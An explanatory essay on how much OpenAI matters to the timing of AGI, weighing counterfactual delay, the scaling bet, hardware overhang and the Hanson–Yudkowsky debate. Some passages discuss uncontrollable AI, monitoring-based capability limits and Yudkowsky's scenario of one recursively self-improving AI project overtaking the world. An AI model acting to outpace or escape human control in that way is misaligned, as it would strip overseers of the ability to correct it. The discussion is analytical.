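# How much OpenAI matters to the pace of progress towards artificial general intelligence

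## What it would mean for one laboratory to be pivotal

OpenAI is the artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that in November 2022 introduced the general public to large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next). Its stated mission is to build artificial general intelligence and make sure that everyone benefits from it. People who follow the field disagree about how much the company affects when such a system arrives. Some think OpenAI sets the pace for everyone else. Others think it is one of several developers who would have reached the same results at about the same time, so progress without OpenAI would have been much the same, perhaps a few months later.

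Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI's own definition, as given in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, is slightly stricter and requires AI that can outperform humans across most such work. Its research pages also use a looser definition, a system that can solve human-level problems, by which AGI arguably arrived some time ago. The choice of definition changes what we need to ask about OpenAI. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, some of its leaders and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke openly of AGI's arrival. Anyone who agrees with them has to ask how much later Astra, or something like it, would have come without OpenAI. For everyone else, part of OpenAI's contribution to AGI is still to come.

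A frontier laboratory is a company that trains models that perform at or near the best in the world. In late 2026 that means OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, with Google close behind. OpenAI and Anthropic held the top five places on the composite of capability tests that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 27 October, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's Astra at 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 46. All three American companies then released new flagships within ten days, by the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026): Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and three more Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai make up most of the rest of the field.

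The table below lists OpenAI's main steps. The entries up to 2017 follow OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), a retrospective by its chief executive, Sam Altman. The notes on what the GPT models of 2019 to 2023 could do follow Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | Founders announce OpenAI; work begins in January 2016 |
| 2017 | A program that plays the video game Dota one against one; a language model that picks up sentiment unprompted; reinforcement learning from human preferences |
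| 2018 | GPT-1 |
| 2019 | GPT-2, which writes coherent paragraphs |
| 2020 | GPT-3, which learns a task from a few examples |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, which reasons step by step |
| September 2024 | o1, the first widely known reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra |

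### Four meanings of "pivotal"

Calling OpenAI pivotal can mean that it has the best model, that it holds a large share of the resources used in AI development, that AGI would come much later without it, or that it changes what other developers do. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Having the best model mostly means having a lead, which is the time between one developer reaching a level of performance and the next developer reaching it. Leads are currently short. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The order of developers also depends on the test. Parekh reports that the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic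 tied at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. On the site Arena, where users vote blind between answers, Google ranked first in the week to 22 November and no OpenAI model made the top ten, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), though the vote measures taste as much as ability. Public rankings also leave out models that companies keep in-house. Axios notes that, days after Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

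A lead in months also shows little about how far ahead a laboratory is unless one knows how fast the field is moving. Parekh, reading values off OpenAI's chart of how well its underlying models predict text, puts the pace of improvement in 2026 at roughly fifteen times that of the previous three years. That probably overstates the change, because the measure leaves out gains from reasoning, which accounted for much of the progress in 2024 and 2025. Still, a two-month lead probably means a larger gap in capability now than it did in 2024.

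The claim about inputs concerns chips, researchers and money. On Parekh's figures, OpenAI has committed about $750 billion to computing, against about $895 billion for Anthropic. A laboratory's share of inputs shows only how much of them it controls. If OpenAI closed, its chips would still exist and its researchers would keep their expertise, so estimating the delay from its share also requires an argument about where the chips, researchers and money would go.

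Counterfactual delay is how much later a given level of AI would arrive if one developer were absent or stopped. This is the sense of importance that bears directly on the date of AGI, and strictly speaking a developer is pivotal only if its absence would cause a large delay. Nobody can measure this delay directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the developer.

The remaining claim is about influence, some of which comes from diffusion, the passing of knowledge from a leading developer to others through papers, products, departing staff or copied outputs. Amodei, for example, was vice president of research at OpenAI and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 before he co-founded Anthropic, now OpenAI's closest rival, according to the introduction to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). To limit copying, Anthropic has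 strengthened its safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, Business Today reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Publication can reveal a company's position as well as its methods. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released internal measurements of its models' progress in November, he acknowledged that competitors would get a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he judged this worthwhile for the sake of shared safety measures (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

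A laboratory can also influence others through pressure, without sharing knowledge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how Anthropic tries to spread safety practices. It asks recruits to tell the firms they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and those firms then take an interest in the practice. He thinks this works best when the company is ahead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a laboratory that races in order to set a good example leads others both to copy the example and to race, and that whether this is worthwhile depends on how good the example is. Both writers have Anthropic in mind, but the mechanism would apply to any leading laboratory, including OpenAI.

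An invented race shows how much these meanings can differ. Two women run a mile. Ana finishes in 4:20 and Bea in 4:21, so Ana was the best runner. How much she mattered to the winning time depends on what Bea would have run without her, which the results don't show. If Bea would still have run 4:21, the winning time without Ana would have been one second slower. If Bea spent most of the race in Ana's slipstream and would have managed only 4:26 alone, it would have been six seconds slower. If Ana had the only good coach in town, who would otherwise have trained Bea to run 4:20, it would have been the same.

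The same reasoning fits in one line of algebra. Let L be OpenAI's lead over the runner-up when it reaches AGI. Let s be the extra time the runner-up would need without OpenAI's knowledge to draw on and without OpenAI's competition to spur it. Let g be the time the runner-up would save by getting the staff, chips and customers that OpenAI would otherwise have had. The counterfactual delay D is then

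D = L + s − g

If the lead L is three months, s is nine and g is four, the delay is eight months. If s is only one month and the other two are unchanged, the delay is zero. (If some third developer would overtake the runner-up in OpenAI's absence, the delay is shorter than the formula gives.) OpenAI can matter even if Anthropic reaches AGI first. L then drops out and the delay is s − g for Anthropic, which could still be large. It could also be negative, if the talent and hardware OpenAI ties up would speed Anthropic up more than OpenAI's ideas and rivalry do. Outsiders can estimate L at least roughly from published scores, and most of the disagreement about OpenAI is about s and g.

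### Never founded, or stopped today

One can ask when AGI would arrive if nobody had founded OpenAI in 2015, or when it would arrive if the company stopped work today. The values of s and g differ greatly between these two cases.

If OpenAI had never been founded, the field would have missed a decade of diffusion from it: GPT-3 as a demonstration, ChatGPT as proof of a market, and the training that OpenAI's alumni took elsewhere. Anthropic would not exist either, at least in anything like its present form, so this counterfactual removes both of the companies that led the October ranking. But everyone involved would also have had more than ten years to do something else. Amodei worked at Google Brain before he joined OpenAI, and he and others like him might have pursued similar ideas inside Google, sooner or later than they did at OpenAI. Any estimate of how much the founding mattered therefore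 depends on guesses about what a few dozen people and their funders would have done without it.

Closing OpenAI today would undo none of that. Rivals already know how to train a reasoning model, Anthropic still has Fable 5.2, and investors have seen the revenue. The field would lose only what OpenAI would have contributed from here on. So it is consistent to believe that OpenAI's founding brought AGI forward by years and that its closure tomorrow would delay AGI by weeks. Someone could also consistently believe that Google would have built an equivalent of GPT-3 on nearly the same date, but that OpenAI's unreleased models now contain an advance no rival is close to.

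Even if OpenAI brought an earlier milestone forward, it did not necessarily bring AGI forward by the same amount. Suppose that without OpenAI the first popular chatbot had appeared two years later than ChatGPT did. Chips would have kept improving in the meantime, so developers would have had better hardware and might have made up much of the lost time before AGI. AGI might then have been delayed by only six months. The delay could also have remained two years if what mattered was the investment that followed the chatbot, since that investment would have started two years later too.

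"Stopping" needs a definition. A bankrupt OpenAI would release its researchers and computing contracts to competitors, which makes g large. If OpenAI instead paused but kept its staff on the payroll and its chips idle, it would release nothing, and while the pause lasted it might slow the field more than a bankruptcy would. OpenAI's partial pauses in 2026 offer some direct evidence about the effects of such a pause, but almost none about a world in which the company never existed.

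### Who needs the answer

Forecasters need to know how pivotal OpenAI is to decide whether they are extrapolating the progress of the whole field or partly that of one company. If several developers would make much the same progress without OpenAI, a lawsuit or a failed funding round there hardly matters to the date of AGI. If OpenAI is pivotal, forecasts should account for what might happen to it. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI stops work next year. If that would delay AGI by two years, the possibility moves the expected date by about ten weeks. If it would delay AGI by one month, the expected date moves by only three days, which is too little to include in a forecast.

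People deciding whether to work at a laboratory face the question on a smaller scale. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race between it and OpenAI towards systems that nobody may be able to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said he believed the company was trying its best, as Axios reported. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to leave. If AGI would arrive only a month later without the employer, one resignation would barely change the date, particularly if the employer fills the post. The case for leaving then has to rest on something else, such as a refusal to take part or the effect of a public exit on other people. Amodei's case for staying in the field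 is that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. That claim is about risk and not dates, so someone could accept it and still think the company has brought AGI closer.

Whether one laboratory is pivotal matters most concretely to those who want a single laboratory to pause. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which he called a substantial delay given how close together the American companies are. The delay is substantial for Anthropic's position, but its effect on the date of AGI depends on Anthropic's rivals. If the leader pauses for six weeks while a rival three weeks behind keeps its speed, the rival reaches AGI first, only three weeks later than the leader would have. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same point about countries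 when he told Axios' readers, in effect, that America cannot pause because China will not. His argument is weaker the more Chinese developers depend on learning from new American models to keep their pace.

Pachocki proposes common limits on capability that all developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone, according to Mint's *Explained*. Such a proposal makes sense if no single company's restraint would slow the field much. A pause by one company can still set a useful example, but only if rivals believe it is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the training begin. The post accepts that the company did delay something, because its stock-market prospectus had already disclosed a delay and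 a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its gains "relative to competitors".

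## The case that OpenAI sets the pace

People who think OpenAI sets the pace usually begin by arguing that researchers follow fashion when they choose what to work on, and that large language models were out of fashion in 2019. OpenAI bet on making them much bigger, and without that bet the field might have left the idea alone for years. The bet also produced a working system that people could try, which attracts far more money than an idea that many experts privately find plausible. Most of the developers now close behind OpenAI then caught up by copying what it had shown to work, so their closeness doesn't show that they could have led. If this is right, s in the formula for the delay (the extra time the runner-up would need without OpenAI's knowledge and competition) could be years.

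### An unfashionable bet

Some of the best evidence that scaling was unpopular comes from the essayist Gwern, who believed in it. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* defended the idea that simple neural networks become intelligent if developers make them large enough and train them on enough varied data, without cleverer designs. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2, yet by Gwern's account researchers showed remarkably little interest when it came out, and much of the limited public discussion was dismissive. Gwern thought the hypothesis so unpopular that few organisations would change their research plans, and considered an arms race unlikely.

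Google's laboratory DeepMind could have afforded to train GPT-3 but, on this view, lacked the conviction. Gwern estimates that training the model cost roughly $5 million and took only about twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. With Google's funds, DeepMind could work patiently through one mental ability after another, while OpenAI, with less money and fewer people, had more reason to stake what it had on a single unproven idea.

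The results of the time didn't clearly favour a bigger model either. Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and Microsoft one with 17 billion. Even Gwern suspected from models of that generation that the returns to size had begun to flatten, and that developers might therefore struggle to justify going past 100 billion. Someone less sympathetic to scaling could easily have taken those results as a reason to stop. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and the returns held up.

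How long the idea would have waited depends on both money and conviction, according to one argument about GPT-3. Somebody attempts an expensive experiment once their resources, multiplied by their conviction, exceed some threshold, so the experiment takes less conviction as computing gets cheaper. By this account, many companies could have afforded to train large neural networks to recognise images years before 2012, but nobody was convinced enough until the cost had fallen to about $1,000. Gwern remarked in 2022 that an option can look obvious afterwards and still go unused, citing businesses that found it fairly easy to modernise once a pandemic forced them to.

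As an invented example, suppose GPT-3 cost $5 million, nobody outside OpenAI would have spent more than $500,000 on such an unproven idea, and the price of the same training run halved every year. Without OpenAI, the next most willing group would have waited for the price to fall tenfold, which takes log₂(10), or about 3.3 years. If that group would have paid $2.5 million, it would have waited one year. The delay would therefore have been long only if OpenAI was much more convinced of the idea than the next most willing funder, and nobody has measured how much more convinced it was.

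The time spans given for this argument are guesses too. Some think a large investment in scaling could have taken anywhere from years to decades without OpenAI. They point to the long periods when neural networks were out of favour, and to the many academics who would happily have gone on building small, specialised systems. A more specific guess, from an online discussion in 2023, is that something like ChatGPT would have come three to seven years later. OpenAI had bet on both scaling up GPT-2 and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers). The person who made the estimate reasoned that few organisations were in a position to make both bets and fewer would have done so soon, but had little confidence in the estimate and asked for better ones.

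Another participant in that discussion thought Google and others were only about six months from releasing their own chatbots. This is compatible with the figure of three to seven years, which applies to a scenario where OpenAI never made its bets. The six months applies to one where OpenAI made them, others learned from them, and OpenAI then held back the product.

### The demonstration and the copies

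The claim that demonstrations lead to more investment holds better for ChatGPT than for GPT-3, the research result behind it. The GPT-3 paper drew little reaction, and the public took notice only after OpenAI let some outsiders use the model, according to Gwern. Investors and an alarmed Google reacted on a large scale only after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which anyone could talk to.

OpenAI almost didn't release ChatGPT. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls a Forbes interview in which OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said, "None of us were that enamored by it." If the AI boom depended on that decision, it could well have started later. But a similarly casual decision at another company could also have started it. Google's PaLM was probably the most powerful language model in the world for a time, and Google chose not to turn it into a product.

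OpenAI's leaders sometimes expected a release to discourage competitors. In October 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Altman told the board that he wanted to publish a model of roughly GPT-3's ability that people could run on their own hardware. In an email that Willison reproduces from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, he wrote that such a release "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". He may have been right about start-ups hoping to sell similar models, but the release could still persuade a large company to enter the market, so its net effect on the pace of progress is unclear.

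Copying is easier than leading, because a follower already knows that the approach works. Gwern notes that it is easier to make something efficient once it exists. A leader's work also creates practical knowledge that no paper contains. Engineers learn how enormous clusters of chips fail by trying to train models on them, and manufacturers adapt their production lines once customers want such clusters. People who hold this view therefore doubt that the rest of the field would simply catch up if the leaders stopped.

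Because followers may be copying the leader, a close field does not prove that any of them could lead, but the possibility of copying is not evidence that they couldn't. Several developers could be within months of each other whether the followers were copying or all of them were working out the same things independently. How soon others matched GPT-3 and o1, and how much OpenAI had published by then, are more informative than the size of the gap.

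### A world limited by insight or by computing power

Whether an earlier ChatGPT means an earlier AGI depends on what limits progress. The person who guessed three to seven years explained this by contrasting two deliberately extreme scenarios.

If computing power is what limits progress, the price of computing alone determines when AGI arrives, because somebody will build it once the price falls far enough. Suppose that happens in 2035. OpenAI can spend heavily and produce GPT-3 and GPT-4 years before they would otherwise have appeared, which gives researchers something to study and the public some warning, but AGI still arrives in 2035.

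If progress is limited only by insight and never by computing, the field has to take a series of steps roughly in order. These steps include the transformer (the network design behind the GPT models), RLHF, and the rules for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more data. They also include expensive trials of existing ideas, such as scaling GPT-2 up to GPT-3. Suppose three steps remain and each takes four years, so AGI is twelve years away. If a company completes one step three years early, everybody can start the next one three years early, and AGI arrives after nine years. It may arrive even sooner, because the early success draws more people to the remaining steps.

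The case that OpenAI sets the pace depends on the world being much like the second picture. As their inventor said, both pictures are false, because developers can make up for a weaker algorithm with more computing power and vice versa. The inventor placed the real world closer to the extreme where progress depends on insight, but gave no supporting measurement.

OpenAI supplied an insight that the field lacked around 2020, which was that computing power would be enough. The chips and money for a much larger model already existed, but hardly anyone wanted to use them that way. OpenAI's contribution therefore mattered even if progress comes mostly from computing power, as the scaling hypothesis holds, although that hypothesis seems to count against the company's importance.

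Once everyone shares that belief, chips become the scarce input. In *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, the investor Elad Gil thinks all the big laboratories are increasingly short of computing power, and that memory chips will hold back construction for at least the next two years. An investor's impression is weak evidence, but if he is right, OpenAI made its own insights less important to the date of AGI by persuading the rest of the industry. It could still affect the date by ordering chips, since chipmakers expand capacity in response to orders, but in a shortage its rivals would buy whatever it didn't.

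### Preparation time

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that OpenAI had on balance reduced the risk that AI destroys humanity, because its products were useful enough to spread and faulty enough to worry people, which let the public discuss AI in concrete terms. He thought that critics who singled out OpenAI were shooting the messenger. One reply objected that if language models were going to appear before AGI anyway, the public would have been warned without OpenAI, so the company deserves no credit for announcing a danger that it had helped to bring closer.

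Another participant objected that the years before language models were of little use to people trying to make AI safe. Researchers then often imagined an AGI that worked like a conventional computer program, and much of what they wrote on that assumption led nowhere. On this view, the preparation time that matters runs from the arrival of language models to AGI, because researchers needed language models to study before they could make technical headway. If OpenAI brought language models forward by x years and AGI forward by y years, it changed preparation time by x − y years.

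If OpenAI brought language models forward by five years and AGI by two, the world has three more years to prepare. If it brought language models forward by two years and AGI by five, perhaps because excitement over chatbots funded everything that followed, the world has three fewer. If computing power alone limits progress, OpenAI did not bring AGI forward at all, and every year by which it advanced language models is an extra year to prepare.

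The person who had drawn the contrast agreed that this was a fair way to put the problem, but guessed that x and y are about equal. They reasoned that language models are useful enough to drive the rest of AGI development, so AGI follows them after a fairly predictable interval whenever they appear. In that case, OpenAI shortened only the less useful years before language models and left the preparation time after them unchanged. Others in the discussion were more critical of ChatGPT in particular. They pointed out that safety researchers could already study earlier models, and that the money ChatGPT attracted went mostly into making AI more capable.

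The timing of the extra years matters as well as their number. *How to think about slowing AI*, a forum post, says that any added time before dangerously capable systems are deployed is good, but that added time is especially good when such systems are close. By that standard, an extra year between GPT-2 and GPT-3 is worth less than an extra year just before AGI. Someone could therefore believe that OpenAI brought AGI five years closer but did less harm than that number suggests.

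### Accumulated hardware

Many people at OpenAI thought that better hardware and research done elsewhere largely determined when powerful AI would arrive. In the company's early days, some of them also defended speeding up AI progress. They argued that if hardware keeps improving while AI research lags, computing power builds up that nobody is yet using for AI, which researchers call a hardware overhang. Whoever then finds the right method can scale it up very suddenly.

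If the computing a laboratory can afford doubles every year, a developer that discovers scaling five years late can build its first serious model with 32 times as much computing. The world may then go through stages in months that would otherwise have taken years. Building early, while computing is expensive, spreads those stages out and gives people time to react to each.

Defenders concede that language models arrived earlier because of OpenAI. Without OpenAI, other developers would have started later, but the larger the overhang, the more of the lost time they would have made up, and the less OpenAI can have brought AGI forward.

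A former OpenAI employee who often heard the argument there thinks the effect was real, and estimates that it did more good than the small AI safety community of the time would have done directly with the extra years. But slower progress would also have given that community more time to grow, and the former employee thinks losses of this kind outweigh the benefit. They also suspect the argument caught on at OpenAI partly because it suited people there.

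A separate objection is that some of the hardware would not have been built without OpenAI. Manufacturers build what customers order, so without ChatGPT there would have been fewer AI chips for a latecomer to use. The later jump would have been smaller, so the delay to AGI would have been longer.

Whatever its merits in 2019, the defence gives OpenAI little reason to hurry now. The title of a 2026 Second Thoughts blog post, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, describes the change. If laboratories already want more chips than they can get, few chips are idle. An overhang could build up again if every developer paused while the chip factories kept running, but a pause by OpenAI alone would create a much smaller one because its rivals would keep using their chips.

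### What would remain if OpenAI stopped today

The argument from unfashionable research applies to the past, since rivals and investors no longer need convincing about large language models. It could apply again if OpenAI were now backing an idea that its rivals dismiss, but outsiders would probably not know. A new demonstration could still redirect investors' money, as o1 redirected research towards reasoning models.

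The case that progress would slow if OpenAI stopped today therefore rests mainly on rivals copying it. If they still depend on OpenAI to find out what works, they would slow down without it, and more so if laboratories can use their best models to extend their own leads. Second Thoughts comes close to this view, claiming that two companies now define the course of AI, while Google is held back by its existing products despite its chips, data and talent. But the other company is Anthropic, which rivals could still copy. One participant in the debate over slowing AI thought language models had become so promising that if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all disappeared, the field would lose only a year or two before others took their place. If that is roughly right, losing OpenAI alone should delay progress considerably less.

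The historical case is stronger, but it would be much weaker if one more well-funded group had been equally convinced of scaling in 2019. There would have been no long wait for somebody to try it, and the demonstration that attracted money and imitators could have come from that group instead. The group would also have had to let people use what it built, which Google at first chose not to do with PaLM.

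If OpenAI stopped, the political response could also delay progress. When the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly about the technology, the direct effect on research was probably negligible, but many researchers and officials took the danger more seriously. If OpenAI shut itself down and said its own models had become too dangerous to develop, it would give up a fortune to make the point, and governments might take steps they now consider impossible. A bankruptcy would also remove OpenAI from the field, but it would carry no such warning.

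## The case that others would get there about as fast

People who doubt that OpenAI is pivotal hold one of two views. The first is that cheaper computing, public knowledge and many small improvements drive AI forward, so no single developer matters much. The second is that a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do nearly all the important work, but the others could make up for the absence of any one of them.

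Both views imply that AGI would arrive at about the same time without OpenAI, but evidence for one often counts against the other. For example, if Chinese developers could reach the frontier without copying anyone, then many developers are capable of this work and the few leading laboratories are less exceptional than they seem.

### Cheap chips and interchangeable designs

In a 2023 forum discussion, participants considered how much the AI safety movement had hastened AGI by helping to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One participant expected that even if this had given the world a ten-year head start in research aimed at AGI, a world without the head start would reach AGI less than four years after ours. They also doubted that the head start was as long as ten years.

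They argue that demand from video games would still have funded graphics chips, whose design happens to suit neural networks, and that other large industries would still have paid for better chip factories. A shopper in that other 2023 could have bought something close to Nvidia's best consumer graphics card, though probably with less of the circuitry meant for neural networks. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford to try a large model, until one of them persuades investors that the approach is promising. The participant used to build fringe AI projects for fun and thought that they and others would almost certainly have noticed the opportunity.

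The latecomers would then move fast because of the hardware overhang. Forty-eight months is also long enough for one or two more generations of hardware. The latecomers wouldn't need to find the same designs, either. The participant thought that several kinds of network could have performed about as well as the transformer, and that researchers mostly find such designs by trying things once the hardware allows it. The later world would take as long as ours did only if progress required a long chain of insights, each depending on the one before, and the participant saw little sign of such a chain.

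Suppose, to use invented dates, that serious work on AGI began in 2010 and succeeds in 2030. In the other world, work starts in 2020 and has to finish by 2034, so researchers must do twenty years' work in fourteen, which is about 1.4 times as fast. That seems possible with far cheaper computing at every stage. It becomes harder if much of the twenty years was spent on things that cheaper chips don't speed up, such as learning to run enormous clusters or building power supplies for them.

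Nvidia's early history supports the claim about hardware. The company did not have neural networks in mind when it created CUDA, its software for programming graphics chips, and in 2009 it refused to give Hinton even one chip. Hardware good enough for the first breakthroughs therefore existed without any AI laboratory asking for it. The data-centre chips of the 2020s, however, depended on AI developers' orders.

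Others in the discussion gave longer estimates. One put the speed-up at around five years on average, and another had assumed that people meant ten to forty. A third person thought there was only about a 3% chance that the speed-up was more than a decade, because computing would have become cheap enough within ten years for somebody to try what the labs are doing now. Another said that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, would have worked on AI anyway. None of them offered a measurement. The estimates also cover everything the movement did, including its part in founding all three companies, so OpenAI's own share should be smaller.

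In another discussion in late 2023, someone made a bolder version of the argument, claiming that AI had arrived about as early as it could have with budgets of around $1 billion a model, because the most impressive results had always needed the most powerful computers available. They compared AI with electric cars, arguing that once batteries were cheap enough, around the time of Tesla's Model S in 2012, somebody would have built a competitive electric car even without Elon Musk.

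GPT-3 doesn't fit this account well, because DeepMind had the money to build it and didn't try. The 48-month estimate allows for such a delay, since it requires only that somebody eventually try and then move quickly.

### The debate over lumpy innovation

How much one developer can matter to progress depends partly on the size of the insights behind it. If a few large insights account for most progress, whoever finds one can jump ahead, but if thousands of small ones do, each developer will usually find only a small part of the total. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this at length in late 2008, in blog posts collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They disagreed about whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. That is a much larger claim than that OpenAI brought AGI forward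 by a few years, but both claims require that one project can have something important that the others lack.

Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool that would privately use its tools to improve those same tools until it could emerge and dominate most industries. The closest real attempt he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people make better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood where computing was going long before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed.

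Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. Useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use the tools. By analogy, a laboratory that saw the importance of scaling early would still need much that only the wider field could supply.

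Hanson then listed what widens or narrows the best competitor's lead over the rest in any field. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when early wins bring resources that make later wins easier. It shrinks when information leaks, when rivals share standards and when firms need one another's products. With more competitors, the runner-up is closer to the winner, but the winner is further above the average. He thought that farming and industry had spread their gains more evenly than earlier leaps in history, mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

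Yudkowsky agreed with the list but thought it left out the most important factor, which he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the advantage that accumulates from early wins explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. If a project's AI could do AI research, for example, a few insights could put that project far ahead, because it would use each gain to make the next before anyone else had caught up with the last.

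Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about this for years. Hanson argued in 1998 that half a dozen big insights couldn't make up most of AI progress. If they did, someone could write them on one page, and anybody who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else, which was plainly not the case. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied with research by the biologist Orr, who disputed that evolution proceeds only by many tiny mutations.

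Hanson's page of insights is a good argument against the idea that a few secrets explain everything, but a weaker one against OpenAI's importance, because one company could hold the small insights too. If a training run depends on ten thousand small tricks and only one team knows most of them, no single leak can remove that team's lead. The wide-field view therefore depends on small insights spreading as well as being numerous. Hanson thinks they generally do spread. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), he writes that projects rarely keep a powerful technique secret for long, and that very lumpy advances are also rare.

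Yudkowsky's best example came later, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go without using anything people had learnt about the game, and played better as a result. He stressed how fast this happened, and thought it fit his picture of progress much better than Hanson's. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* (2018), Hanson replied that one large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how large advances usually are, just as people learn little about earthquakes in general from one great earthquake. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

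Hanson also proposed a test that divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. In most fields the results follow nearly the same distribution, in which a few papers collect far more citations than the rest. If machine learning advances in bigger lumps than other subjects, its citations should be more unequal than theirs, but Hanson expected that they weren't. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his broader claim that, by this measure, academic progress isn't lumpy in any field.

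The test has serious gaps. Hanson added that citations might reflect an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, in which case every field would produce the same curve however lumpy its progress, though he thought this unlikely. Unpublished methods also collect no citations, so the test misses the work that a secretive laboratory would use to stay ahead. And small steps can add up to a sudden result. One reader cited the first nuclear bomb, which depended on many small improvements that each added nothing to the yield until together they produced a 22-kiloton explosion.

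Someone who thinks OpenAI sets the pace could cite GPT-3 and o1 as Hanson's two large advances in a row, although GPT-3 was mostly a much larger GPT-2. The large step was OpenAI's bet on building it, and Hanson's evidence about the size of insights is little help in judging the effect of bets. He could be right that AI advances through small insights, and one company's willingness to gamble could still have changed when AGI arrives.

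Hanson's forecasts also give some reason for caution. According to AI Impacts, he thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that progress was unlikely to come in jumps large enough for it to arrive without much warning. A century looks far too long now that some of the industry's leaders say AGI is already here. This suggests that he misjudged how fast progress could be, though it doesn't refute his account of innovation, since many small steps can follow one another quickly.

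### Shared ideas, few firms

Hanson is also sceptical that only a few companies would be able to use ideas that spread widely. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he compares the fear of a few all-powerful AI systems to Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would come to dominate each industry. Most scholars no longer expect this, he argues, because a firm does better to buy from someone else than to do a job itself, except in certain conditions, such as when the job needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions.

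Hanson was discussing a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who pictured advanced AI as a large collection of narrow services from many suppliers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Hanson quotes, expected that a single general system would outperform such a collection at most tasks once somebody could build one. The industry has so far developed as Shah expected, since its leading products are general-purpose models that a few companies sell for almost every kind of work.

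Cost is one reason there are so few of these laboratories. In late 2023 a forum participant estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would cost between $300 million and $700 million. Even if every method were public, few organisations could pay for a run of that size, and those that could would need unusual confidence to do it. This is compatible with Hanson's account of ideas, but it suggests a few competing laboratories rather than many.

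### What if all three stopped?

Estimates differ widely within the few-laboratories view. A commenter other than Samin on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, thought it plausible that AGI would arrive five to ten years later if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all stopped. The comment, apparently from 2025, was a reply to a claim that Anthropic would achieve little by stopping alone. The estimate is a guess with no calculation behind it, and it covers three companies together, so people who quote it as a measure of OpenAI's importance are misusing it.

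The participant based this guess on seeing no strong evidence that any other group was pursuing AGI nearly as effectively. In their view, start-ups weren't making a serious attempt, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers were largely following the three leaders, and Meta was pursuing a dead end based on the ideas of its scientist Yann LeCun. They gave o1 as an example. Many researchers had been toying with reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning, but the field put vast resources into it only after OpenAI showed a striking result.

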